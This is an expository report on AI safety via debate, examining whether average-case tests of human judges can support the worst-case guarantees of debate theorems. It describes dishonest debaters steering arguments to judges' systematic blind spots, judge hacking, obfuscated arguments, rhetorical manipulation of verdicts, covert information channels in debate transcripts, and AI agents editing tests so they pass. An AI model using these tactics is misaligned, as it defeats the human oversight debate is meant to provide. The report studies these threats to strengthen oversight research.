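# Can average-case tests of human judges support worst-case debate guarantees?

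## How debate is meant to work and what is asked of its judge

AI safety via debate is a method for training AI systems on tasks whose results people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, a judge decides who won, and the training process rewards the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They had human judges in mind, though the judge may be a person, a group or another AI model. Debate is one of several approaches to scalable oversight, the problem of giving accurate feedback to systems that can do more than their supervisors can. Theorists have since proved that an honest debater wins under certain conditions. Other researchers, mostly in separate projects, have measured how well people judge debates in practice.

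### A disputed code change

Suppose that an AI system has written a large change to a company's software, and someone has to decide whether the change works. An expert could read all of it, but training requires a great many such decisions and careful reading is slow. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how a debate would work instead. The system that wrote the code defends it, and a second system reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The defender traces the function step by step on that input and argues that the value is right. The reviewer disputes one step, a call to a library (ready-made code that the program uses), claiming that the library does not behave as the defender assumes. The defender cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the documentation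 covers a different version from the one on the company's live systems. A person can then look up the version number and decide who is right, without having understood the change.

The judge has checked one of the thousands of facts that bear on the code. That fact is evidence about the rest only because the reviewer could attack any line and had every incentive to choose the weakest, so if its best objection fails, the others would probably have failed too. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a professional's move was good but can count the score at the end. One game between strong players is evidence about the opening move, even though a full explanation would have to cover all the games they could have played instead. The inference needs debaters of roughly equal strength, because a weak reviewer's failure to find a bug is poor evidence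 that there is none.

In the 2018 version of debate, both debaters see the question and state an answer, then take turns making brief statements up to a limit, and the judge picks a winner. The game is zero-sum. The debaters may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. Irving and colleagues hoped that training would lead both to tell the truth as convincingly as they could. This hope depends on their central claim that, in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. They treated whether this holds in any particular setting as an empirical question.

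### Why the verdict matters so much

People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a photograph, and a system can learn these by imitation. They cannot perform other tasks but can recognise when they are done well, as in the 2018 paper's example of a robot doing a backflip. Debate is for tasks where a person looking straight at the result cannot tell good from bad. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, gives the example of judges who cannot tell from reading a piece of code whether or how it will run. Automatic checks help where they exist, but Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that many tasks have fuzzy descriptions that no automatic check captures, and that AI systems in slightly misconfigured training environments often cheat, for instance by editing the tests so that they always pass. Researchers could train a second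 system to point out flaws, but its criticism may have a subtle flaw, and so may the reply. A debate lets the two sides go back and forth until they reach something the judge can settle.

The verdict is also the training signal. After a debate, training adjusts the systems so that whatever won becomes more likely next time. In the 2018 proposal, the system can simply state its answer without a debate once training is over. A wrong verdict therefore affects more than one question, because if a way of arguing persuades the judge of a false answer, training makes the systems use it more often. Researchers call this *judge hacking*, which means winning by exploiting a judge's reliable mistakes instead of by being right. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes a similar effect in AI agents that do safety research under human review, where optimisation concentrates the agents'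 mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

It was unclear from the start whether people judge debates well enough. In OpenAI's 2018 announcement of *AI safety via debate*, Amodei and Irving acknowledged that people might be poor judges, either because they cannot decide even the simplest disputed facts or because they believe whatever they want to believe. Irving and colleagues argued that a debate does little harm if it ends in an honest admission that nobody can settle the matter, but that successful lies "could be disastrous".

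### The judge as an oracle

Proofs about debate need a mathematical model of the judge. Theorists borrow one from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. It is called an *oracle*, and it answers any question in a single step. The proofs don't model how it reaches the answer. The *human oracle* takes a question *u* and returns *O(u)*, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) also covers a more realistic version in which each answer is an independent random draw, so the same question can get different answers at different times.

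An AI system's work then becomes a long list of steps, some of which call on the oracle. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The system has instructions to leave out any study with clear methodological flaws. Whether a flaw is "clear" is a matter of human judgement, so every study requires at least one call, and checking the whole review might take thousands. In a debate, one debater writes out all the steps, the other points to a step it says is wrong, and the judge examines only that step, so the number of calls stays fixed however long the review is.

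Writing out every step can be too much work. In *recursive debate*, a debater splits the claim into a few subclaims, one of the two debaters picks a subclaim to pursue, and the process repeats with that subclaim. The chain ends at a *leaf question* small enough for the judge to answer directly, such as the library version in the code dispute. If every claim splits into ten and the splitting goes four levels deep, there are 10,000 leaf questions, and a single debate reaches one of them.

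In this theory, an *honest* debater gives correct answers and follows the strategy that the protocol's designers prescribe. A *dishonest* debater defends a wrong answer or departs from that strategy, by any means. The labels describe only conduct, not motives. In experiments, researchers usually assign one debater the true answer and the other a false one.

In the simplest form of the oracle model, the correct answer to a leaf question is by definition whatever the oracle returns, so the judge cannot be wrong. Real judges can be wrong, so the theory has to assume, rather than prove, that their answers are good enough. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, explains that the usual theory assumes that an enormously long procedure, one that could put every leaf question to the human oracle, would give safe results. That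 assumption has to cover both mistakes that vary each time a question is asked and mistakes that people make every time.

### Random and systematic error

A *random error* varies from one asking to the next, so it averages out when the judge answers the question repeatedly. The judge makes a *systematic error* reliably on a given question. If a judge has a 70% chance of answering a leaf question correctly, independently each time, taking the majority of five answers raises the chance to about 84%, and taking the majority of 21 raises it to about 97%. If the same judge always gets another question wrong, asking 21 times produces 21 wrong answers. A judge can also fall between these cases, leaning toward the wrong answer without always giving it.

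| Times asked | Right 70% of the time | Right 30% of the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| 5 | 84% | 16% | 0% |
| 11 | 92% | 8% | 0% |
| 21 | 97% | 3% | 0% |

*Chance that the majority answer is correct, if the askings are independent.*

Repetition amplifies the judge's existing leaning, so it helps only on questions where the judge is right more than half the time and hurts on the rest.

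Suppose Judge A has a 70% chance of being right each time it is asked any of a hundred leaf questions, while Judge B is always right on seventy of them and always wrong on the other thirty. If a researcher asks each question once, both judges score about 70, so the score doesn't distinguish them. If the researcher asks each question 21 times and takes the majority answer, A's score rises to about 97 and B's stays at 70. With the same 21 repetitions, a dishonest debater who chooses where the debate goes wins about 3% of the time against A, whichever question it picks. Against B it wins every time, provided that it can find one of the thirty questions B gets wrong and lead the debate there.

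This is why Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) expect random errors to average out over training and worry only about systematic ones. Their paper, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, sets out how a developer might argue that a debate-trained system is safe. In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, the cognitive scientist Konstantinos Voudouris identifies the same problem, that debaters can steer arguments towards a judge's blind spots. Replacing the single judge with a jury helps when the jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but when the jurors share a bias, pooling their votes can make the error worse, as in the table's middle column.

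### Flaws that nobody can find

Debate can also fail when the judge makes no mistake. An *obfuscated argument* contains a flaw that neither debater can locate, even though both may know that it is there. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports that this problem arose in debates between people, and illustrates it with RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two unknown primes. A quick test proves that the number has factors, but nobody knows how to find them in any practical time. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime because it has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater cannot tell which. Whichever half it challenges, the dishonest debater splits that half again, and so on down to a leaf question about a few candidate factors. Almost every leaf claim is true, so the judge almost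 always correctly finds nothing wrong, and the false answer survives. Better judges would not help, because the debaters cannot find the flaw to show them. The rules of the debate have to change, and newer protocols try to solve the problem this way. Judge error and obfuscation still need separate evidence, because a protocol that defeats obfuscation depends on correct answers at the leaves.

### From an error rate to a guarantee

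Most experiments with human judges are *average-case tests*. Researchers sample questions and arguments without searching for those that fool the judge, then report how often judges err. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), for example, people chose between two statements about a scientific or technological development before and after reading a debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The debaters were two copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5 that followed written instructions and had not been trained to beat these judges. Some studies do make the arguments manipulative on purpose. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that four rhetorical tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, but this result is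 also an average over dialogues that the researchers had prepared.

A *worst-case guarantee* holds whatever strategy the dishonest debater uses. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, for instance, require the honest debater to be likely to win against every possible opponent, including one with unlimited computing time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the guarantee of their 2026 protocol average-case because it allows wrong answers on a small fraction of the questions under debate, but it still covers every strategy available to a dishonest debater of a given computing power. The newer protocol of Li and colleagues extends the guarantee to each individual question. Unlike a laboratory error rate, neither guarantee averages over the arguments a debater might make.

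In the 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues trained an image classifier to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels picked at random. It was right 59.4% of the time, with errors scattered fairly evenly across the digits. The classifier then judged debates in which two programs, one honest and one lying, took turns choosing which pixels it saw. The honest program won on 88.9% of the images, so its choices more than made up for the liar's. But the liar's wins clustered on claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9, because a 5 passes easily for an 8 and a 4 for a 9. The judge was a program, and human weaknesses may be less regular, but its results on random pixels did not predict how often or where it would fail against an opponent who searched for its weaknesses.

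A study of human judges measures their error rate on the questions and arguments in its sample. A proof about debate covers every strategy, provided the judge's answers are good enough on whatever leaf questions the debaters raise. Using the study to show that people meet this condition requires a further premise about how they judge the questions and arguments that a debater trained to win would choose. The question is what evidence could support that premise, and how much of it average-case tests can provide.

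## What each debate theorem requires of the judge

Every proof about debate makes some assumption about the judge, and the assumptions differ. The 2018 theorem requires a judge that never errs. Later theorems allow answers that vary from person to person, or a limited share of wrong answers. Evidence that people satisfy one assumption may not be evidence that they satisfy another, so a study of human judges has to start from a particular theorem.

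### Four quantifiers

Most of a theorem's assumptions are expressed by quantifiers, which are phrases such as "for every", "there is" and "on average over", and four of them matter here.

The quantifier over top-level questions, the ones being debated, determines whether honest play wins on every question or only on most questions from some distribution. The quantifier over strategies determines whether the theorem covers all dishonest debaters or only those that a computer of a certain size could run. The quantifier over leaf questions determines whether the judge must answer all of them correctly or may get some wrong, in which case it matters who picks the ones the judge gets wrong. The quantifier over the judge's randomness determines whether the judge has one fixed answer to a question or draws a fresh one each time, and whether those draws are independent.

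An average-case test averages over all four at once and reports a single percentage.

The order of the quantifiers also matters. Some debate theorems show only that for each dishonest strategy there is an honest one that wins, so the honest debater may have to change strategy whenever the dishonest one does. Rock-paper-scissors has this weaker property, since every move can be beaten but no move beats all the others. In the stronger form, a single honest strategy beats every dishonest one.

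### A judge that never errs

Irving and colleagues stated their theorem in terms of PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. The class includes perfect play at Go with a limit on turns and counting the primes below an enormous number. They proved that every problem in PSPACE has a fast judging algorithm under which optimal play in the debate gives the correct answer. An equally fast judge that checks a single proposed answer, with nobody arguing against it, can handle only the class NP, which most theorists believe is much smaller.

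The judge in this theorem is an algorithm that reads the whole debate, returns yes or no, and makes no mistakes. The proof can also use whichever algorithm suits the problem, whereas training has to use human judges as they are.

The prime-counting example shows that a single error by the judge can defeat the theorem's guarantee. Alice states how many primes there are up to some number *x* and how many up to *x*/2. If her total is false, her count for at least one half of the range must also be false, and Bob names that half. They keep halving the range until a single number remains, and the judge tests whether it is prime. Now suppose the judge is right about every number except 561, which it takes for a prime. (561 is 3 × 11 × 17, but it fools one well-known quick test.) Alice adds one to the true total and always puts the extra prime in the half that contains 561. Her counts for the ranges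 without 561 are all correct, so Bob can only challenge the half that contains it. The debate therefore ends at 561, where the judge sides with Alice. If *x* is a billion, testing the judge on thousands of random numbers would almost certainly not reveal the error.

Irving and colleagues described their complexity results as analogies and did not expect trained systems to solve everything in PSPACE. They took the theorem as a reason to hope that a weak judge need not limit a strong system.

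An exact judge also needs to read very little of a debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits the judge has to inspect. When one debater writes out every step of a computation and the other disputes one of them, the judge reads only the pointer to that step, its claimed result and its two inputs. For a computation of *s* steps, this is log₂ *s* + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million steps. Letting the judge make random choices brings no improvement for problems in PSPACE. Reading so little is a drawback when the judge is a person, because if the verdict depends on one small check, nothing else in the debate can make up for getting that check wrong.

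### A judge whose answers vary

In doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues model a judgement as the answer of a randomly chosen person. Each leaf question therefore has some probability of getting a yes, and the randomness represents disagreement between people.

Alice works through the task and states that probability at each step that calls for human judgement. Bob can stop her at any step and object. The protocol then puts the disputed question to many judges and compares the share who answer yes with Alice's probability. In the review of caffeine research from the previous section, Alice might say there is a 3/4 chance that a rater finds a clear flaw in a certain study. If Bob objects and about three-quarters of the raters do find one, Alice wins. The raters only have to answer yes about as often as Alice predicted, so no single rater has to be right.

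The theorem holds for every top-level question and every dishonest strategy. The honest debater wins with probability at least 3/5, and repeating the debate and taking the majority result raises that probability arbitrarily close to 1. The honest debater does little more work than the task itself requires.

In exchange, the theorem restricts the tasks. A task is *K-Lipschitz* if replacing the judges with any other set changes the probability of the final answer by less than *Kη*, where *η* is the largest difference between the two sets' probabilities of answering yes to any leaf question. An average over many judgements easily meets this condition, because small changes in each answer barely move it. Asking whether the number of yes answers is odd or even falls far short, because changing one answer reverses the result.

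The number of judgements grows with the square of *K* but not with the length of the task, which is why the number of queries is called constant. The constant is large. With *K* = 1, the protocol's formula gives about 20 million answers to the one disputed question, enough to detect an error of 1/600 in Alice's probability. Proofs like this seldom aim for small constants, and the computer-checked version of the theorem has different ones, so 20 million is not an estimate of how many answers would be needed in practice.

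Two assumptions about the judges remain. The first is that answers are independent even when the same question comes up again, as Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) spell out when restating the model in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. A single person who remembers the question does not satisfy this, but a new person for each answer might. The second is that judges' decisions are independent of the debate, and Holland and colleagues warn that the framing of true evidence may influence a judge's later decisions. They also show that, even when the verdict is correct, a debater can use the debate to convey information unrelated to the question. The protocol tolerates slightly inaccurate probabilities, so a debater can slightly misstate many of them without losing, and these misstatements can carry the information. The amount can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

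The other assumption is harder to test. In this theorem the correct answer is whatever the full task would yield, more than two-thirds of the time, if every judgement call went to the judges, so a bias that all the judges share becomes part of the correct answer. The Lipschitz condition can be used to compare real judges with ideal ones if the two differ little on every leaf question, because it depends on the largest difference rather than the average. If people reliably get a single question wrong, they differ from the ideal by 1 on that question, and the theorem then allows the result to change by as much as *K*. If *K* is 1 or more, that places no limit on the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open what happens when the judge is wrong on some subset of questions, and their conference slides list questions that people systematically get wrong as future work.

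### Arguments that survive small errors

In recursive debate, Alice doesn't have to write out every step, but the protocol is vulnerable to obfuscated arguments. The prover-estimator protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues addresses these arguments by not requiring Bob to find the false subclaim.

Alice, the prover, answers the question and splits her answer into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim in turn. Until the last round, the protocol compares Bob's probability for the current claim with the one implied by his probabilities for its parts. In the last round, it compares his probability with the judge's answer to a leaf question. Alice's reward is proportional to Bob's error, and it is negative if she named the wrong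 direction. When one subclaim in ten is false and neither debater can tell which, Bob can give each a one-in-ten chance of being false. Alice is then unlikely to pick the false one, and Bob's probability for any other is only slightly off.

An honest Alice also needs protection, because a dishonest Bob could defeat a sound argument by being slightly wrong about every subclaim. The protection is a condition called *ρ-stability*. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every *ε*, any random corruption of the true subclaim answers that changes each answer with probability at most *ε* changes the argument's conclusion with probability at most *ρε*.

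Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that most published studies find a drug effective, when two-thirds of them do. To overturn the majority, a sixth of all studies would have to change their result, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. If someone picks that quarter at random, each favourable study has a 1/4 chance of being overturned. The conclusion is overturned every time, which is four times as often as any one favourable study, so ρ = 4. Li and colleagues discuss a case where 50 of 99 studies are favourable. Overturning one of the 50 at random always overturns the conclusion, and each has a 1/50 chance of being picked, so ρ = 50. For a claim that needs every one of a thousand steps to be correct, as a mathematical proof does, ρ = 1,000.

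The July 2026 version corrects an error in an earlier preprint. Chen, Li and Xun, three of the paper's authors, found and fixed it. The original definition of stability used *conditional* probabilities, meaning the chance that a subclaim is wrong given the answers to the others. The corrected definition uses *marginal* probabilities, meaning the chance that a subclaim is wrong when the other answers are not given. The 50 studies illustrate the difference. If exactly one is flawed and nobody knows which, each has a marginal chance of 1/50 of being flawed. But if 49 turn out to be sound, the remaining one is certainly flawed, so its conditional probability is 1. A condition that considers only small changes in conditional probabilities misses this case, which is the one that overturns the conclusion. Anyone who judged an argument stable under the preprint's definition should check it again.

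The corrected theorem has two halves. In both, *d* is the number of layers of subclaims.

- If Alice knows the answers to all her subclaims and her argument is ρ-stable, she can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average over the protocol's random draws, whatever Bob does. This holds for all but a small fraction of top-level questions.
- Whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob can hold her average earnings to 1/ρ^(d+1) times the fraction of questions that she answers correctly, plus a small allowance. He needs more computing than she does, but by a bounded factor.

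The second half is an average over top-level questions, and it has the weaker order of quantifiers, since Bob's strategy may depend on Alice's. It does not need stability, because an unstable argument may lead the protocol to reject a true answer but does not help a dishonest Alice. Both halves, however, assume that the judge's answers are exactly right.

Li and colleagues proved the stronger form for the same class of problems. In their protocol Bob first checks whether Alice's argument is too sensitive, and if it is, she loses at once. Otherwise he draws a subclaim at random, with probabilities computed from the structure of the argument, without needing to know which subclaim is false. In the drug example he would draw one of the favourable studies. If Alice is lying about the majority, at least a quarter of those subclaims must be false. One honest strategy for Bob now works against every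 Alice, on every question. In a single debate he catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρ^d, and an honest Alice never loses. For ρ = 4 and five layers that is 1 in 1,024, so the protocol has to run thousands of times. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol that treats the judge as a black box can use substantially fewer judgements. They too assume that the judge is exact.

### How much judge error the margin can absorb

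The prover-estimator theorem contains no term for judge error, but its effect can be estimated from the protocol's payoffs. The calculation below was made for this report and is not a published result.

Let *δ* be the probability that the judge gives the wrong answer to the leaf question that a debate reaches. The judge answers only in the last round. Alice's payoff in that round is the difference between the judge's answer (0 or 1) and Bob's probability, with its sign set by the direction she named. Reversing the judge's answer changes this payoff by at most 1, so judge errors change each debater's expected payoff by at most *δ*.

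An Alice who is always honest earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1), and one who always answers wrongly earns close to zero. The difference between these payoffs is the honest margin. Errors can lower the honest payoff by *δ* and raise the dishonest one by *δ*, so the honest Alice is sure to earn more only if *δ* is less than half the margin.

| ρ | Layers (d) | Honest margin | Judge error must stay below |
|---|---|---|---|
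| 2 | 3 | 1/16 (6.25%) | 1/32 (about 3.1%) |
| 4 | 5 | 1/4,096 (about 0.024%) | 1/8,192 (about 0.012%) |

The margin is this thin because each round has to be worth ρ times as much as the one before, so that an honest Alice can recover her earlier losses once Bob's errors are exposed. With ρ = 2 and three layers, the opening comparison between Alice's answer and Bob's first estimate, which rewards Alice for being right about the original question, has a weight of 1/16. The next rounds have weights of 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, and the judge's round has a weight of 1.

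These thresholds assume that Alice lies on every question. If she lies on only a few, she loses only a few hundredths of the margin, and a much smaller *δ* can hide that loss. Brown-Cohen and colleagues derive from their theorem that, once training has settled, Alice answers wrongly on less than a fraction 5*ε* of the questions, where *ε* measures how closely the setting meets their assumptions. Carrying judge error through the same proof adds 2*δ*ρ^(d+1) to that bound. With ρ = 2 and three layers, an error rate of 1% at the leaves adds 32 percentage points. With ρ = 4 and five layers, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 adds about 82. The actual damage may be smaller, since some errors will help the honest side and training may fail to exploit others, but the theorem guarantees nothing tighter than these upper limits.

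Repeating a question can reduce random errors. A judge who is right 70% of the time, independently, would reach the stricter threshold in the table if the protocol took the majority of about 80 answers to each leaf question. Repetition doesn't remove systematic errors, which remain part of *δ*. Showing that *δ* is very small also takes many judgements. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 1/32, a researcher needs about 95 leaf judgements without a mistake. For 1/8,192, the number is about 24,500. In both cases, the judgements must be on leaf questions that trained debaters would reach.

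A similar problem arises in the protocol of Li and colleagues. An honest Alice never loses under an exact judge, but under an inexact one she loses a fraction *δ* of her debates. A lying Alice may lose as few as 1/ρ^d of hers, so if *δ* is near 1/ρ^d, the two can have similar loss rates.

In a quite different model of debate, judge errors can also lead to a larger number of errors in the trained system. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study debaters who do not know in advance how the judge will rule and have to learn from verdicts alone. Suppose the best possible learner makes *m* mistakes in total when every verdict is right. Lechner and colleagues construct problems in which *k* wrong verdicts force any learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to *m* × *k*. By comparison, a learner who is shown the correct answer after every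 round, except for *k* rounds in which the answer is corrupted, makes about *k* mistakes plus a term that grows more slowly, so its error rate approaches the corruption rate. In debate, the error rate may never approach the rate of wrong verdicts. If *m* is 10 and 1% of the verdicts are wrong, the system's error rate could be of the order of 10%. Lechner and colleagues leave open how common such problems are among the tasks that people want AI systems to do.

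### Wrong answers in any position

Some computations can tolerate wrong answers from the judge. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) use this property in *How to Avoid Debate* to remove the second debater, because they doubt that the two systems will be equally capable or that one will be truthful.

Their starting point is an impossibility result. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, proved that no general method of short proofs can verify computations that consult a random oracle, a black box with random answers, if the verifier may check only a small part of those answers. Interaction between the prover and verifier does not help, nor does assuming that the prover has limited computing power. As Goldwasser and Kalai (2026) explain in *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*, a cheating prover can replace one oracle answer with a false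 one and carry out every other step correctly. If the result depends on that answer, the verifier will notice only by checking it. Debate avoids this obstacle because an opponent can point to the false answer.

Chen and colleagues assume instead that no small group of answers decides the result. A computation is *ε-robust* if its output stays the same when at most a fraction *ε* of the oracle's answers change, no matter which ones. The definition also covers computations whose later questions depend on earlier answers. A false result then requires more than a fraction *ε* of the answers to be wrong, and random checks will find a wrong answer.

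In Chen and colleagues' most efficient protocol, the prover commits to all the questions and answers with a short cryptographic fingerprint, so it cannot alter them later. It also proves that the result follows from them. The verifier then picks about 1/*ε* positions at random and puts those questions to the judge. If more than 1% of the answers are false, 300 checks have less than a 5% chance of missing every false one. The guarantee covers every cheating prover that runs in a reasonable time. They also give less efficient versions that hold against provers with unlimited computing power.

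The positions the verifier checks must stay secret until the prover has committed. Goldwasser and Kalai made the method non-interactive by using a private key to hide which answers the verifier will check. They also proved that a fixed, public checking rule cannot work if the verifier makes few checks and the published setup is short, even for a computation that only takes the majority of the judge's answers. Their other method removes the need for robustness by having the oracle digitally sign each answer. This suits a database, but a human judge's signature proves only that the judge gave the answer, not that the answer is right.

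Robustness helps with fallible judges as well as cheating provers. If a computation is ε-robust when it uses people's answers, and people are wrong on at most a fraction *ε* of the questions it asks, then correcting their mistakes would not change the output. The result is therefore the same as it would be with a perfect judge, whether the mistakes are random, systematic or placed by an adversary.

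The fraction applies to the questions in one computation, however, while a laboratory error rate is measured over a wider pool of questions. Suppose a literature review requires 1,000 judgements and is robust to 5% of them being wrong, which is 50 mistakes. A judge who errs on 1% of all questions would make about 10 mistakes if the errors fell evenly. But a judge with the same overall error rate could make all of those errors on questions about crossover trials, in which each patient receives both treatments in turn, and get half of those questions wrong. A review of crossover trials would then contain about 500 mistakes. Geoffrey Irving has proposed a protocol for a judge who errs on a small fraction of all questions, which is a different assumption from ε-robustness and needs different evidence.

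ε-robustness and ρ-stability are close relatives. Li and colleagues note that a robust way of combining answers also has a bounded ρ, of at most about 1/*ε*. The drug example tolerates changes in nearly a sixth of all studies, which gives a limit of 6, and its true ρ is 4 because Bob can restrict his draw to the favourable studies. Both conditions concern how an argument combines its evidence, and a researcher can examine that without recruiting a single judge. For machine-checkable material such as mathematical proofs, where one wrong step is fatal, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check the steps and leaving only the fuzzier claims to debate.

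### Leaf questions and whole transcripts

Human judges do a different job in most theorems than in most experiments. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the verifier in the formal analyses is an algorithm that needs only a few human judgements to catch a false claim. The algorithm applies the rules, tracks the argument and determines the winner. The human answers leaf questions, such as whether a study has a clear flaw or which version of a library is installed. In the last round of prover-estimator debate, Alice must supply the material for the leaf question without seeing the rest of the debate, so that she cannot tailor it to what came before.

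In experiments, the person judging usually reads the whole exchange and decides who is right. The participants in the study by Carro and colleagues did this, as do the judges in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which distinguishes its protocol from the theoretical ones. Among the proofs, only the 2018 theorem has a judge that reads the full debate, and that judge is an algorithm that never errs.

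The 57.6% accuracy on whole debates in the study by Carro and colleagues therefore does not mean that *δ* is 42.4%. A participant who picks the wrong side may have misjudged a fact, lost track of the argument, or mistaken fluency for truth, and only a misjudged fact would count as a leaf error. Leaf error could therefore be far lower than the error on whole debates. It could also be higher on some questions, because a reader of the whole debate has context that a person answering one isolated question lacks, and because the questions that trained debaters dispute to the end are likely to be the hard ones. Since neither rate can be calculated from the other, a researcher who wants to estimate *δ* has to ask people leaf questions in the form the protocol would use.

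The table lists the conditions under which each theorem holds. "Never errs" means that the proof defines the judge's answers as correct.

| Theorem | Top-level questions | Dishonest strategies covered | Judge's answers | Judge's randomness | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues, 2018 | Every question | All, with unlimited computing | Never errs, on the whole debate | None | The proof picks a judge to suit the problem; honest play may also need unlimited computing |
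| Brown-Cohen and colleagues, doubly-efficient debate | Every question | All, with unlimited computing | Define the truth, shared biases included | Independent draw each time | Small changes in the judges' probabilities move the result by less than *K* times as much |
| Brown-Cohen and colleagues, prover-estimator debate | Average over a mix | All within a computing budget; Bob may adapt to Alice | Never errs, at the leaf | None | Alice knows the answers to her subclaims and has a ρ-stable argument, or true answers may lose |
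| Li and colleagues | Every question | All; one honest strategy suffices | Never errs, at the leaf | None | Sensitivity of at most ρ at every layer; on the order of ρ^d debates |
| Chen and colleagues | Every question whose computation is ε-robust | All that run in a reasonable time | Up to a fraction *ε* of one computation's answers may be wrong, anywhere | None | About 1/*ε* random checks; no opponent |
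| Goldwasser and Kalai, unsigned answers | Every question whose computation is ε-robust | All that run in a reasonable time | As for Chen and colleagues | None | The prover must not know which answers the verifier will check |

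## What an average error rate implies once arguments are chosen to win

If a study finds that judges are wrong on 1% of leaf questions, that rate applies to the mix of questions in the study. A debate theorem depends on the judges' error rate on the questions that debaters bring them after being trained to win. A short calculation shows how far apart the two rates can be and what would keep them close.

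### The same judge, a different mix of questions

The *natural distribution* is the mix of questions that people ordinarily meet, or that a study happens to sample. The *induced distribution* is the mix of leaf questions that trained debaters actually bring before the judge. For a question *q*, let μ(*q*) be its share of the natural mix, ν(*q*) its share of the induced mix and *e*(*q*) the chance that the judge gets it wrong. Adding up over all questions gives the two error rates:

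- natural error rate: ε = Σ μ(*q*) *e*(*q*)
- induced error rate: δ = Σ ν(*q*) *e*(*q*)

Now let *w*(*q*) = ν(*q*)/μ(*q*). This is the factor by which debaters over-represent the question. Let *W* be the largest such factor for any question. Replacing ν(*q*) with *w*(*q*) μ(*q*) gives

δ = Σ *w*(*q*) μ(*q*) *e*(*q*) ≤ *W* × Σ μ(*q*) *e*(*q*) = *W*ε.

The error rate in debates is therefore at most *W* times the measured one. If the measured rate is 1%, this limit reaches 100% when *W* is 100, so the measurement gives no useful limit for any *W* of 100 or more.

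The judge who gets half of all questions about crossover trials wrong and everything else right has a measured error rate of 1% if crossover trials make up 2% of the test set. If debaters end 40% of their debates on crossover trials, those questions are 20 times as common as in the test set, and the judge is wrong 20% of the time. If they end every debate on crossover trials, those questions are 50 times as common, and the error rate is 50%.

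The limit describes the worst case. The exact ratio of δ to ε is the average of *w* over the judge's mistakes, weighted by how often each mistake occurs in the natural mix. If the debaters' choice of questions were unrelated to the judge's weak points, that average would be about 1 and the laboratory error rate would also apply to debates. Training makes them related, because a dishonest debater gains by ending on questions that the judge gets wrong and an honest one gains by avoiding them. The ratio therefore depends on which debater has more control over the question the debate ends on.

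Even a modest increase in judge error when arguments are chosen to win can violate the theorems' assumptions. By the earlier calculation, prover-estimator debate with ρ = 2 and three layers requires judge error below about 3.1%. A natural error rate of 1% could therefore rise by a factor of about 3 before reaching that limit, and a rate of 0.1% by a factor of about 31.

The derivation assumes that every question the debaters raised had some share of the natural mix. If the study could never have sampled a question, *w* is infinite and there is no limit. The derivation also assumes that a question has the same chance of a wrong answer wherever it comes up. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, pointed out that people err more when they are tired, rushed or manipulated, and that manipulation pushes their errors in a predictable direction. If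 a debater's wording can change the answer, *q* must represent everything the judge reads, and hardly any such text occurs twice. A researcher can keep *w* manageable by counting types of question, such as all questions about crossover trials. The limit then covers shifts between types, but not a debater who picks the most confusing question within a type.

### Searching for one argument that works

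Now suppose that an attacker independently draws *N* candidate arguments for a false answer, each with the same chance ε of fooling the judge. All of them fail with probability (1 − ε)^N, so the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − ε)^N. For ε = 0.1%, this is 63% with 1,000 candidates and about 95% with 3,000.

| Chance that one argument fools the judge | 10 candidates | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
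|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

*Chance that at least one candidate fools the judge, if the candidates are independent.*

The formula gives the chance that at least one of the candidates is a winning argument. To use that argument, the attacker has to identify it, which requires verdicts from the judge or from a good imitation of the judge. When Liu and colleagues prepared their manipulated debates, they had a language model stand in for the judge and kept only the candidates in which the manipulation moved its verdict towards the intended side. This screening needs no human verdicts, but it can find only weaknesses that the model shares with people.

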